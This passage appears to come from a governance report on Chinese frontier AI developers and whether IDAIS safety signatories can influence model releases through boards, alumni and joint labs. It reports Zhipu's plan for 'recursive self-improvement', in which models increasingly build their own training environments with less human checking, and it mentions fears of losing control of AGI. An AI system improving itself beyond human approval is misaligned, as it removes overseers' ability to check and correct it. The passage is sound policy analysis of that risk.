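Zhipu's income statement reports research and development as a single line, so it doesn't show whether the company spent anything like these sums on safety. Zhipu did buy "large model evaluation services" from outside suppliers, but evaluation can mean testing how well a model writes code or testing whether it helps someone build a weapon. Verifying the demand that looked easiest to check therefore requires a figure for safety spending, which only the company can supply. Publishing it would cost Zhipu almost nothing, and Zhang Peng could ask for it at the next results announcement.

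Zhipu's stock market listing also had no visible safety budget. The company expected to spend about 70% of the net proceeds, or HK$2.9 billion, on research into general-purpose models, and to split the rest equally among its developer platform, partnerships and investments, and general expenses. Safety work could fall under the research allocation, a third of which would be about HK$970 million.

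Tang signed the Venice demand for monitoring and automatic shutdown after release, which his company Zhipu could not have met for most of the copies of its models then in use. In 2024, about 84% of Zhipu's revenue came from models that customers ran on their own machines, where it could monitor only what the customer allowed. By late 2025, developers had also downloaded its open-weight models more than 45 million times.

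Zhipu has since moved towards selling access through a programming interface, where customers send requests to models on Zhipu's servers. This is easier to monitor, because Zhipu can inspect the traffic and cut off a user. By March 2026, according to Caixin, these sales were running at RMB1.7 billion a year, sixty times the rate of a year earlier. Demand from programmers, rather than the Venice statement, produced this change. Zhipu has no such control over copies of its models that people have already downloaded.

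Delay has also become much more expensive. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) valued the company at HK$51.8 billion when Zhipu set its share price. On 22 June 2026, after the launch of GLM-5.2, its value reached HK$1 trillion. A 1% fall from that level would cost shareholders HK$10 billion, and with a 5% stake Tang would bear about HK$500 million of it. The other shareholders won't ignore losses of this size, even if a founder does.

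### Speed, AGI and what Zhipu tells investors

In Caixin's account, the founders' big decisions were about scale, cost and products. After OpenAI launched GPT-3 in May 2020, they committed the company to large models and took part in developing Wudao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Training on that scale proved slow and expensive, so they turned to smaller models. In late 2021 they returned to models with more than 100 billion parameters, bought second-hand graphics chips from game developers to save money, and released GLM-130B in August 2022. Later they argued over what to build and chose coding tools that carry out tasks over chatbots.

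Most of this happened before either man signed anything, and a business magazine's reporters are unlikely to look for a postponed release. The account still shows that the founders change course quickly in response to a rival's model or the cost of training, and a safety norm would have to compete with those pressures.

Zhipu's declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In its prospectus, the company traces its founding to "the bold idea of pursuing innovation toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) in China". One of the twelve major risks listed in the summary is that AGI might not arrive, since development is at an early stage and there are "substantial uncertainties" about whether anyone will achieve it. The scientists in Venice worried that people would lose control of AGI if it did arrive.

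The other eleven risks are the usual ones for a young technology company, such as strong competition, dependence on suppliers of computing power, the possible loss of senior staff, and changing regulation. None of the twelve concerns a model that helps someone make a weapon or escapes its operators' control, and none refers to a statement that a founder has signed. Hong Kong makes directors personally responsible for the accuracy of a prospectus. That rule applied to Zhang Peng but not to Tang, who is not a director.

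In its summary of risks for investors, Zhipu did not treat its founders' signatures as obligations, or the dangers they had signed about as major risks to the business. These omissions are not evidence of hypocrisy. Lawyers draft risk factors to protect a company from shareholders who lose money, and a non-binding statement creates no liability to disclose. A global catastrophe would also be odd to present as a risk to the share price. Still, American developers have publicly discussed severe risks from their own models without frightening off investors.

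The company also lists a "management and advisory team with extensive research and industry experience" among its strengths. The summary does not name the advisers, so the phrase alone is not evidence that Yao, Xue or Zhang Ya-Qin is connected to Zhipu. Alpha Spread lists Zhang Bo, a senior scientist outside the founding group, as chief scientist and describes Tang only as a co-founder. Zhang Bo was also an early investor, with 2.65% of Liu's partnership, or about 1.3% of the company at its founding. IDAIS does not list him as a signatory.

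IDAIS and Caixin both call Tang the chief scientist, and he and Zhang Bo may share the title or have held it at different times. If Zhang alone holds it, Tang has neither a board seat nor the post under which he signed in Venice. His influence over what Zhipu releases would then depend on his shares, the founders' voting agreement and whether his old laboratory colleagues are willing to listen to him.

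## Board seats: who holds them and what directors can do

Tang Jie has influence at Zhipu without sitting on its board. A professor with no shares or job at the company would find this much harder, and a directorship would be their most formal route to influence. Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin have no board seat at Zhipu or MiniMax. Zhang is an experienced company director, but his known seats are at companies outside the frontier group.

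### What a board decides

Zhipu is incorporated in mainland China, so Chinese company law divides decisions among its shareholders, board and management. Shareholders elect the directors and approve changes to the company's capital. The board decides business and investment plans, hires and dismisses the chief executive, and sets the basic rules of management. The chief executive and his staff make most other decisions. The law has no rule on model releases, so a board can require its approval for each one or leave them all to management.

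Zhipu's board met 15 times in 2025 and considered 79 proposals, about five per meeting. The company was preparing to list that year, so many of the proposals probably concerned shares and finance. Knowledge Atlas' *Launch of GLM-5.2* (2026), a short notice to investors under Zhipu's old English name, was issued in the board's name. It covers the model's abilities, its release with open weights and the increase in paid use the company expected, but not safety testing. It is unclear from the notice whether the directors voted on the release or were only told about it.

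Hong Kong's listing rules require at least three directors, and at least a third of the board, to be independent non-executives, one of whom must have accounting or financial expertise. Holding more than 1% of the company's shares normally counts against a director's independence. MiniMax says in the chapter *Directors and Senior Management* of its December 2025 draft prospectus that these directors bring independent judgement to strategy, resources, key appointments and standards of conduct, take the lead when conflicts of interest arise, and check the company's performance against its goals.

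Suppose an independent director thinks that management is about to release a model without testing whether it could help someone make a weapon. Hong Kong's governance code, which companies must follow or explain why they don't, provides for several things the director can ask for:

- an item on the agenda of a regular board meeting;
- information directly from senior managers, beyond the papers they chose to circulate;
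- independent professional advice at the company's expense;
- minutes that record the director's concerns and any dissent.

Under Chinese company law, a third of the directors can also call for a special board meeting, which the chairman must convene within ten days. Three of Zhipu's nine directors are independent, so they can do this on their own. But they would then need five votes to stop the release.

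Directors who are outvoted can resign. Hong Kong requires the company to announce a director's reasons for leaving, including any disagreement with the board. A resignation over safety is therefore one of the few boardroom events outsiders could see, though a director who wants to stay on good terms can cite other commitments instead.

### Zhipu's nine directors

Zhipu named its directors at the foot of *Change of the English Name of the Company* (2026), a filing dated 14 July.

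| Director | Category | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Liu Debing | Executive, chairman | Co-founder |
| Zhang Peng | Executive | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Zhang Xiaohan | Executive | Company management |
| Li Juanzi | Non-executive | Co-founder, Tsinghua computer scientist |
| Li Jiaqing | Non-executive | Legend Capital, an early investor |
| Wang Meng | Non-executive | No management post |
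| Yang Qiang | Independent | Machine-learning researcher |
| Xie Deren | Independent | Tsinghua accounting professor |
| Xu Wenming | Independent | Joined the board in June 2026 |

Zhang Peng, who signed the Beijing statement, is on the list, but Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Tang are not. Xu, the newest member, joined at the annual general meeting on 22 June. He also became chairman of the remuneration committee and a member of the nomination committee, according to GMT8 Press' *Knowledge Atlas (02513): Xu Wenming appointed as independent non-executive director* (2026). Tang Ying, an independent director who was still on the board a week before the meeting, had left by July. The same nine directors were in place when Zhipu published its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) on 31 August.

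Li Juanzi is the professor best placed to bring a norm to this board. She founded Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group in 2001, and Tech Buzz China (2026) lists Zhang Peng and Tang among her former students. She also sits on the audit committee with Yang and its chairman, Xie. However, she is a founder who votes with the controlling group, so she is hardly an outside check on it. She also has no public record as a signatory.

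The independent directors also have ties to the founders. Xie works for Tsinghua, which held 3.5% of Zhipu, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese AI companies' ownership. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) covered a conference Tang convened, and Yang appears to be the researcher of that name who joined a panel there. These ties don't breach the independence rules, which mainly concern money, management posts and family. Founders may listen more closely to a director they already respect, but that director may also be more reluctant to embarrass them.

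### Whether any committee is responsible for safety

Zhipu's board has four committees: audit, remuneration, nomination, and "ESG and Strategy" (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance). None has AI safety in its title, but the ESG and Strategy committee's remit comes closest to covering it. The committee's three members review the company's strategy and large investments and study its main ESG risks. Zhipu lists "science and technology ethics and AI security" among 22 ESG topics, which also include water use and rural revitalisation. The committee could therefore ask for the results of a dangerous-capability test, but its listed duties don't require it to.

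Zhipu's Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee sits below the board but has a more direct role, examining models before development and again before launch. Those are the right stages for applying a safety norm. However, the measures the company describes mostly concern forbidden content and personal data. They include rules for labelling training data in line with "core socialist values" and a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms. Testing whether models help with biological weapons would expand the committee's work, and anyone proposing it would need management's support more than a board vote.

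The board took a firmer public position in the August results. Zhipu told investors that outside teams independently assess a model's high-risk abilities before the company publishes its weights, and that only verified researchers and institutions get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. It also claimed that external parties, rather than the company, judge the balance between releasing a capability and reducing its risks. But Zhipu did not name the assessors in the announcement, say what result would stop a release, or assign the matter to a board committee.

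The same announcement includes a plan relevant to the red line on self-improvement, which Zhang Peng endorsed in Beijing. Under the heading "Fully Self Training", Zhipu says it wants each generation of its models to build the environments in which the next one trains. It calls this recursive self-improvement and reports that an early form appeared in the first half of 2026. By this account, Zhipu has not crossed the red line, because many engineers still take part and the company promises that humans will keep the final judgement of capabilities and risks. But it next plans to build and check environments more autonomously, which means less of the human assistance that the red line requires. A director who wanted to apply the red line could ask who gives approval and at what stage.

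The remuneration committee might be a good place to start because it makes recommendations on executives' pay. Its chairman could propose that part of a bonus depend on completing safety tests before a release. Xu would need to find someone independent to confirm that the tests had taken place, but he would not need to understand them himself.

### MiniMax and the private companies

MiniMax's prospectus also provided for nine directors, four of them executives. Yan Junjie, the founder, is chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. The other three are the chief operating officer, Yun Yeyi, and the heads of the language and visual model teams, Zhao Pengyu and Zhou Yucong. With two research leaders on the board, directors who asked about testing would at least have colleagues there who could answer.

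MiniMax's two non-executive directors are Chen Yingjie, who manages strategic investment at Alibaba, and Liu Wei, a co-founder and the president of the game developer miHoYo. The independent directors are Huang Guobin, a former investment banker; Wang Pengcheng, an accounting professor and former audit partner; and Zhu Huaxing, a theoretical physicist at Peking University. None of the three Tsinghua scientists is on the board.

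No MiniMax committee is explicitly responsible for AI safety, though the audit committee's oversight of risk management is broad enough to include it. The corporate governance committee, which Zhu chairs, monitors legal compliance and the code of conduct. Much of its remit concerns conflicts between ordinary shareholders and the founder, Yan, because his shares carry extra votes. According to WireScreen, the founder's side held 72.1% of the votes at listing. Yan's vehicles held 22.7% of the shares after a share sale in July 2026. In Hong Kong, the extra votes don't count when shareholders elect or remove an independent director, so Yan cannot use them to dismiss Zhu. On most other questions put to shareholders, he can outvote everyone else.

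Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek do not have to publish anything comparable. Chinese start-ups have often put a holding company in the Cayman Islands on top of the Chinese business, with investors and founders holding their shares abroad. Chinese filings cover only the business underneath, so a director named there may have less power than someone on the holding company's board. What is known is mostly about control:

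| Company | Who is in control | Known about the board |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% of the Beijing company | No full public list |
| StepFun | Register awaiting an update after its conversion in April 2026 | Yin Qi became chairman in January 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng has an 81.6% economic interest in the Hangzhou company | No full public list |

StepFun's chairman once studied under Yao, but this does not give Yao a board seat. StepFun dismantled its offshore structure in April 2026, and both it and Moonshot are reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong. A prospectus from either company would name every director and describe each committee's duties. At DeepSeek, the reported terms of a June 2026 funding round left the commercial investors without votes. The only outside holder with a vote is a national AI fund, with 0.28%. An independent director's influence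 there would depend almost entirely on Liang's willingness to listen.

Nobody sits on both the Zhipu and MiniMax boards. Chen is the closest the group has to a shared director, as he works for one frontier company and helps oversee another. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder in MiniMax, with 12.6%, and Tencent has invested in all five of the independent developers that WireScreen studied. If practices pass between these companies through their boards, investors are better placed than professors to carry them. But Chen's career has been in accounting and investment, so he is more likely to advise on funding than on testing for dangerous abilities.

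### Zhang Ya-Qin's seats

Zhang's best-documented directorship is at Horizon Robotics, a Beijing company that makes chips and software for assisted and automated driving. Horizon listed his other posts in the *Directors and Senior Management* chapter of its October 2024 draft prospectus.

| Company | Business | Zhang's position | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Robotics | Driving chips and software | Independent non-executive director | January 2020 |
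| AsiaInfo Technologies | Telecoms software | Independent non-executive director | December 2018 |
| Chinasoft International | IT services | Non-executive director | December 2008 |
| WPP | Advertising | Non-executive director | January 2021 |
| NIO | Electric cars | Former director | Left before October 2024 |

None of these is a frontier company. Hong Kong requires companies to disclose seats their directors held at other listed companies in the previous three years, so a seat at Alibaba or Tencent would have been disclosed. The rule does not cover private companies such as Moonshot, and Zhang may have joined or left boards since 2024. He was also president of Baidu until 2019, before it released a chatbot.

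His role at Horizon goes beyond his one vote in twelve. In an earlier draft from March 2024, *董事及高級管理層*, the company planned for him to chair the remuneration and corporate governance committees and sit on the audit committee. He would help set executives' pay, review compliance and examine the company's risk controls. A safety-minded professor would want these powers at Zhipu. At Horizon the obvious danger is a car crash, and asking hard questions about that is useful work for a director, but it has little to do with the IDAIS red lines.

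The appointment also suggests that scientists may join boards through people they already know. Horizon's founder, Yu Kai, was deputy head of Baidu's research institute until June 2015, and Zhang became Baidu's president in 2014, so they probably knew each other well before Zhang joined the Horizon board. Zhang also sits on the board of AsiaInfo, a telecoms software company with no frontier model, alongside its chairman, Edward Tian, another IDAIS signatory. It is the only board known to include two signatories.

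### Yao, Xue and the rules on outside posts

Neither Yao nor Xue is a director of Zhipu or MiniMax, and WireScreen's survey of the industry lists both as academics, not as people running companies. There is less evidence about private developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. Either academic could hold an unpublicised seat at one of them, though a company that recruited a Turing Award winner would have good reason to advertise it.

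One possible explanation is that the state limits such posts. In October 2013 the Communist Party's Organisation Department issued Document 18, which bars serving officials from company positions. Retired officials need approval, may not take pay, and must wait three years before joining a company in the area they used to oversee. In 2011 the Ministry of Education told Party members who lead colleges and departments at its universities, which include Tsinghua, that in principle they should not hold company posts. The university's Party committee can make exceptions, and later rules gave universities more discretion to approve them.

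Yao and Xue both lead parts of Tsinghua. The main ban in Document 18 probably does not cover them, because running a college and advising ministers are both different from holding government office. The university rule depends partly on Party membership. In the survey that WireScreen draws on, seven of 52 people were Party members, and they were officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive. Yao, Xue and Zhang do not seem to fit that description, though a survey of public profiles could easily miss a membership.

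Zhang held several directorships while he was dean of a Tsinghua institute, so the rules evidently did not keep every Tsinghua dean off company boards. Yao and Xue may have declined seats, or no frontier company may have offered them one. The rules could still have a small effect, since a professor who needs the university's approval might prefer an advisory role that attracts less attention.

### What directors carry from one company to another

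The best-known evidence that directors spread practices between companies is Davis (1991), *Agents without Principles?*, which studied how Fortune 500 companies adopted "poison pills" between 1984 and 1989. A poison pill makes a hostile takeover far more expensive by letting every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares cheaply. Davis used event-history analysis, which estimates how a company's circumstances affect its chance of adopting something in a given period. Companies that shared directors with earlier adopters were more likely to adopt a pill, even after he accounted for differences in ownership.

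Davis and Greve (1997), in *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s*, compared the pill with the "golden parachute", a large payment to executives who lose their jobs in a takeover. Pills spread quickly through shared directors, while parachutes spread slowly and mostly between companies in the same area. Shared directors therefore mattered much more for pills than for parachutes, even among the same companies in the same decade. Davis's later work with Chu found that shared directors no longer explained how practices spread, which is another reason not to treat the 1991 result as a general law.

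Poison pills were almost ideally suited to spreading between boards through shared directors. A board could adopt one at a single meeting, without asking shareholders, using text that lawyers had already written. The pill cost almost nothing that year and protected the managers who had to agree to it. A rule that delays a model until it passes a safety test has few of these advantages. Engineers have to design the test, and they may need to repeat it for every release. The closest equivalent to a poison pill would be a published safety framework, which a board can copy from a rival and approve in one meeting. Davis's result makes it plausible that a shared director could spread such a framework, but it is much weaker evidence that the director could get a release postponed.

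Research on professors is a little more encouraging for the signatories. *Professors in the Boardroom and Their Impact on Corporate Governance and Firm Performance* (Francis, Hasan and Wu, 2015) examined American companies in the broad S&P 1500 index from 1998 to 2011. Around 40% had an academic on the board. On average, those companies performed better, made better acquisitions, and had more patents, which were cited more often. They also paid their chief executives less and were more willing to dismiss one who performed badly. But the link with overall performance came from professors without administrative jobs.

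Cho and colleagues (2017) found something similar in *Professors on the Board*. In their data, 38.5% of S&P 1500 companies had a professor as a director, and these companies had higher social responsibility ratings. The link was significant only for professors in specialised fields such as science, engineering and medicine, and it was weaker if the professor held an administrative post. On this evidence, Li Juanzi looks like a more promising director than Yao, Xue or Zhang, who have all been deans. A person who runs a college has less time for board papers and more to lose from a quarrel with a company that hires the college's graduates.

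Neither study assigned professors to companies at random, and companies with good reputations or strong research may be more likely to invite them. The social responsibility ratings are also a poor measure of AI safety. Companies score higher for charitable giving, environmental policies and treatment of staff, among other things, all of which they can improve without delaying their main product. Zhipu gave RMB13.47 million to public causes in 2025, about 0.4% of its research spending. A director who persuaded it to double its donations would have made it look more responsible without making any model safer.

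China's 2013 rule, Document 18, allowed a cleaner test because it forced officials off boards whether or not their companies wanted to keep them. *China's Anti-Corruption Campaign and Financial Reporting Quality* (Hope, Yue and Zhong, 2020) compared companies that lost such directors with similar companies that did not, before and after the rule. Financial reporting improved more at the companies that lost them. A plausible explanation is that the officials had protected those companies from scrutiny, and managers became more careful once that protection was gone. The wider anti-corruption campaign could also have contributed to the difference, since it may have frightened well-connected companies more than others.

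The result shows that a well-connected director can make a company less careful. But it is about officials and accounts, so it cannot show what a computer scientist would do about model testing. If Yao or Xue joined a frontier company's board, the managers might hear more about red lines, but regulators might also assume the company needed less oversight.

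## Students, alumni and joint laboratories

Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin are not known to sit on any frontier company's board, but Tsinghua graduates help to run several of these companies. Graduates' ties to the signatories vary in closeness. A student whose research a signatory supervised probably met him regularly for months or years. A student in a programme that a signatory runs may have known him well or may only have heard him lecture. Other graduates share only the university with him, and Tsinghua has tens of thousands of students.

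| Person | Post | Link to a signatory | Time at Tsinghua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Yutao | Co-founder and chief technology officer, Moonshot | Tang Jie supervised his doctorate | Entered 2011 |
| Yang Zhilin | Founder and chief executive, Moonshot | Worked in Tang's laboratory as an undergraduate, later in Yao's institute | 2011–2015, and again by 2021 |
| Yin Qi | Chairman, StepFun | Entered Yao's undergraduate programme | From 2006 |
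| Yao Shunyu | Chief AI scientist, Tencent | Graduated from Yao's undergraduate programme | 2015–2019 |
| Zhou Xinyu | Co-founder, Moonshot | Same department as Tang, no known supervision | Entered 2011 |

None of the five is known to have studied under Xue, who teaches public policy, or under Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded his Tsinghua institute only in 2020.

### Moonshot's founders and their teachers

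Yang arrived at Tsinghua to study thermodynamics, switched to computer science and joined Tang's laboratory, according to Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026). Tang called him "the best and most talented student" he had seen in years. Yang did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Ruslan Salakhutdinov and William Cohen, finishing in 2019, according to Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026). He has also published with Yoshua Bengio, one of the four scientists who later convened IDAIS.

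Zhang Yutao studied under Tang for longer. Tech Buzz China's *ZHANG Yutao (张宇韬)* (2026) describes him as Tang's doctoral student and a core developer of AMiner, the academic search platform that probably supplied Zhipu's first technology. Zhang and Yang founded Recurrent AI, then left in early 2023 to start Moonshot. Zhou, who played guitar in Yang's student rock band, joined them as the co-founder responsible for model training.

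Yang later held a post in Yao's institute. *NLP From Scratch Without Large-Scale Pretraining* (Yao, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) lists him at Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Recurrent AI. (The first author is Yao Xingcheng, not Andrew Yao.) Andrew Yao leads both institutes. Yang called himself an assistant professor at Tsinghua at the time, so he was a junior academic under Yao as well as a company founder. This link to a signatory is more recent than any from Yang's student days, though deans know some junior staff well and others hardly at all.

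The paper that documents the post is about training language models with less computation. Its method searches a large collection of text for the small part relevant to a task, then trains a model on that part and on examples of the task together. On eight classification tasks, it matched or beat standard models with about a hundredth of the computation. The team hoped this would let more researchers build their own language models. The paper was not about safety, and few people working on language models in 2021 would have expected it to be.

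Tang now competes with his former students. Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and a month later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and open weights. Yang controls Moonshot's Beijing company, so persuading him might be enough to change a release. But if Tang had privately urged him to hold K3 back for more testing, Yang could reasonably have suspected a commercial motive.

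A delay at both companies would remove that suspicion, and Tang, unlike most professors, has his own model that he could delay. His history with Yang might make the idea easier to raise, but an agreement between competitors to postpone products could create problems under competition law. Neither company has announced any such plan.

### Graduates of Yao's programme

In 2005, Andrew Yao founded an undergraduate computer science programme at Tsinghua, usually called the Yao Class. Yin Qi entered it the next year, according to Tech Buzz China's *YIN Qi (印奇)* (2026). He later took a master's degree at Columbia University, and in 2011 he co-founded Megvii, which is best known for face recognition. He became chairman of StepFun in January 2026 and also chairs Qianli Tech, which is connected to the carmaker Geely.

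Yin therefore studied under Yao as a student in the degree programme Yao ran, which is a weaker tie than personal supervision. The link also cannot easily explain why Zhu Yibo, a StepFun co-founder, signed the Shanghai statement, because he did so in July 2025, about six months before Yin became chairman.

Yao Shunyu went through the programme more recently. LabIndex, a directory of AI laboratories, lists him there from 2015 to 2019 and as a doctoral student at Princeton from 2019 to 2024. He joined OpenAI in June 2024, and Tencent made him its chief AI scientist in December 2025, according to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026). He reports to Tencent's president, Martin Lau.

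If Tencent became more careful under Yao Shunyu, the reason might well be his time at OpenAI rather than the influence of his old professor, Andrew Yao. OpenAI had a published safety framework when Yao Shunyu worked there building AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. He could have learned about dangerous-capability testing from colleagues whose job it was. A convincing case for Andrew Yao's influence would need evidence specific to him, such as correspondence or a test he had proposed.

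Among 52 leading figures in Chinese AI, WireScreen counted 16 former Microsoft employees, most of whom had spent time at the company's research laboratory in Beijing. Five of the 52 currently work at Tsinghua, though this figure isn't directly comparable because it covers present jobs rather than past ones. Still, the counts show that these people could have met at Microsoft as well as at the university. StepFun's chairman and chief executive both worked at Microsoft, and so did Zhang Ya-Qin. If Zhang worked with either of them there, that may be a closer connection between StepFun and a signatory than Yin's undergraduate degree.

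### The timing test

The table compares the year each person left the teacher's laboratory, programme or institute with the date the teacher first signed an IDAIS statement.

| Person | Signatory | Left | Signatory's first IDAIS statement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin Qi | Andrew Yao | About 2010, if he took the usual four years | October 2023 | 13 years |
| Yang Zhilin, as a student | Tang Jie | 2015 | September 2024 | 9 years |
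| Yao Shunyu | Andrew Yao | 2019 | October 2023 | 4 years |
| Zhang Yutao | Tang Jie | Probably before 2023 | September 2024 | Probably 2 years or more |
| Yang Zhilin, as a junior academic | Andrew Yao | Some time after November 2021 | October 2023 | Less than 2 years, or none |

All the student links fail the test if the teachers took up the subject only when they signed. Even if they took it up earlier, Yao would have had to discuss extreme risks with undergraduates by 2010 for Yin to hear about them in class, and by 2019 for Yao Shunyu to hear about them. Tang would have had to do so by 2015 for Yang to hear about them.

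A teacher could have passed on general caution that early, but is less likely to have taught the specific norms. In 2015 nobody was testing language models for help with biological weapons, because the models could barely write a coherent paragraph. A student might have learned to take low-probability disasters seriously and worked out the rest much later, but then it would be almost impossible to separate the teacher's influence from the student's temperament.

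Yang's time in Yao's institute comes closest to passing this test. His last known connection to it dates from less than two years before the Oxford meeting, and he might still have held the post when Yao went there. By then ChatGPT had been out for almost a year and Yang was running Moonshot. The two could quite plausibly have discussed dangerous models in 2022 or 2023, but nothing on record shows that they did.

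Six years after leaving the laboratory, Yang worked on Wudao, the large-model project that Zhipu had joined, so he had professional dealings in Tang's circle. Tang had not yet signed anything at that time.

Yao Shunyu made his first public appearance for Tencent at the AGI-Next Summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026 (Yu, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent*). He told the audience, "Recently I've been busy building models and products." The summit appears to be the conference that Tang convened that month. Chinese model developers clearly see one another, and some of the signatories, at events like this. But attending the same event is poor evidence that a professor has asked a former student for a safety test, and no public record shows Tang or Andrew Yao making such a request.

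Students who arrived after October 2023 could have heard the norm in class, but few of them will soon be in a position to make decisions. Yao Shunyu, who rose unusually fast, took about six and a half years to go from his first degree to the top research job at Tencent. Yang founded Moonshot eight years after his first degree. At Yao Shunyu's pace, a student who graduated in mid-2024 would reach a comparable post around the end of 2030.

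### How many recruits come from Tsinghua and Peking University

A norm could also spread through the researchers whom the companies recruit, who far outnumber founders and chief scientists. The most detailed figures come from the Hoover Institution (2026), a research centre at Stanford University, which traced the careers of the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers.

A study of seven DeepSeek papers found affiliations for 271 of their 356 authors. Of those 271, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The share of all 356 would be about 41% if the other 85 had all worked abroad, and about 65% if they had all stayed in China. Either way, DeepSeek relies heavily on people trained in China. The 31 researchers who appear on all seven papers are more international, since only ten of them are known to have spent their careers entirely in China.

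The Decoder reported that the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the largest source of researchers in the 2025 edition of the study, ahead of Peking University, Tsinghua and Sun Yat-sen University. It counted 53 researchers connected to the Academy or its institutes. According to the Hoover Institution's account of the method, that edition covered 211 authors, so about a quarter of them were connected to the Academy.

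The counts probably miss some graduates of both universities because they rely on OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers and their authors' institutions. Someone who took a first degree at Tsinghua but published nothing there would not be counted as a Tsinghua researcher. The catalogue also records only affiliation, so a person it links to Tsinghua may have had no contact with any signatory.

Even if a large share of DeepSeek's recruits came from Tsinghua, that would be weak evidence of who makes the company's decisions. Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek and studied at Zhejiang University, in the same city as the company. Fifty junior researchers who had attended Yao's lectures could not postpone a model if Liang wanted to release it. They could complain together or leave, which would give them some influence because the company depends on scarce talent. But they would first have to agree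 with Yao, and attending his lectures doesn't guarantee that they would.

At Zhipu, it is hard to say who counts as a recruit. Tech Buzz China's *DONG Yuxiao (董昱潇)* (2026) lists Dong both as an associate professor in the Tsinghua group where Tang works and as a member of Zhipu. He has contributed to several of the company's models, including GLM-130B and ChatGLM. Students in the group may therefore learn from people building Zhipu's products long before applying for a job, although they are more likely to learn how to train a good model than when to withhold one.

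The *Current Students* page for one professor's group at Yao's institute, Tsinghua IIIS, shows a 2026 doctoral graduate going to ByteDance, one master's graduate going to an investment firm and another to a maker of infrared sensors. One group is too small a sample to estimate a rate, but it illustrates how a professor's contacts in frontier companies grow by one or two people a year without anyone planning it.

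### Safety teaching now

Yao's newest way of reaching students is through Tsinghua's College of AI, which opened in 2024 with him as dean. Tsinghua IIIS reported that in March 2026 Fynn Heide, chief executive of the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, led a delegation there for a joint seminar on AI safety with Yao and other experts. A required weekly course lasting a term would matter more than a seminar with visitors.

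Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, also listed three new courses in its review of the first half of 2025: one on large models and generative AI, one on computing in biology, and an introduction to modern AI. None has safety in its title. Titles are a rough guide, because a course on large models could spend several weeks on misuse and loss of control or skip them. Reading lists and exam questions would be better evidence of what students had to learn.

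Besides lecturing, Zhang supervises doctoral students. Tsinghua AIR reported that one of the ten winners of Tsinghua's top undergraduate scholarship in 2024 would stay on for a doctorate with him. That student belongs to the first generation who could learn the norm directly from Zhang after he had signed IDAIS statements. The student works on robots and may never join a frontier company.

The college is too new to have much of a record of placing safety graduates. Once it has one, the graduates' roles will matter as much as their employers. A graduate who joins a company's safety team can run tests that nobody there had time for. One who joins the team training the flagship model has less time for safety but is closer to decisions about it. Graduates who become professors or move abroad may do excellent research without affecting when Chinese companies release their models.

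It is also unclear whether students still act on what they were taught once they have a manager and a deadline. Eesley and Wang's mentoring experiment suggests by analogy that a supervisor who cares about AI risk might lead more students into safety jobs. But the experiment did not measure anything like objecting to a launch that colleagues have worked on for a year, which is much harder than choosing a job at 22.

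If Tsinghua made a safety course compulsory, researchers could run a more relevant test by comparing the last students who missed the course with the first who took it, since the two groups would otherwise be much alike. An end-of-term opinion survey would be easier but much less useful, so the researchers would need to follow both groups into their jobs and ask about specific acts, such as reporting a failed test to a manager or refusing to sign off a release.

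### A laboratory shared with ByteDance

Zhang's strongest documented link to a frontier company is SIA Lab, a joint laboratory of ByteDance and his institute, AIR. It opened at Tsinghua on 11 October 2024, about five weeks after Zhang attended the Venice meeting. The lab works on pre-trained large language models and aims for more general and scalable intelligent systems, according to Tsinghua AIR's *AIR established the Joint Research Center for Scalable Large Model Intelligence Technology* (2024). Zhou Hao, an associate professor at AIR, co-directs the lab with Wang Mingxuan, a senior researcher on ByteDance's Doubao model.

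At the opening, Zhang said AIR would concentrate on basic and cutting-edge research, while ByteDance would bring users, data, computing power and engineering. He spoke of "deep mutual trust and a common belief in the development of artificial intelligence", according to ByteDance Seed's *ByteDance and Tsinghua AIR Establish Joint Research Center to Advance Industry-Academia-Research Collaboration* (2024). Neither side named safety as an aim of the laboratory, although ByteDance listed it among the wider interests of its Seed team, which builds Doubao. People don't usually raise awkward subjects at opening ceremonies, so little can be inferred from Zhang's silence about what he told ByteDance in private.

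Neither partner announced a budget. Liu Yiqun, who heads Tsinghua's research office, thanked ByteDance for its "strong support". The company supplies the computing power, which is the expensive part of this kind of research, so it bears at least a large share of the cost. It is unclear who pays the Tsinghua researchers.

ByteDance is one of many companies that support AIR. Tsinghua AIR reports that Xiaomi's charitable foundation backed nearly 20 projects of the institute's own choosing, and that the carmaker BYD and the video company Kuaishou signed contracts for specific technologies. GDS, a data-centre operator, sponsors the chair held by AIR's executive dean. A gift for open-ended research leaves a professor free to study safety, while a development contract requires the professor to deliver what the customer ordered. A joint laboratory falls between the two because both partners help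 choose the projects.

#### The DAPO paper

SIA Lab became widely known in March 2025 through a method for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made two main changes to the usual procedure. It set separate limits on how far one training step could raise or lower the probability of a piece of text, which gave the model more room to try unusual approaches. It also dropped problems on which all attempts succeeded or all failed, because the model could learn nothing from comparing those attempts.

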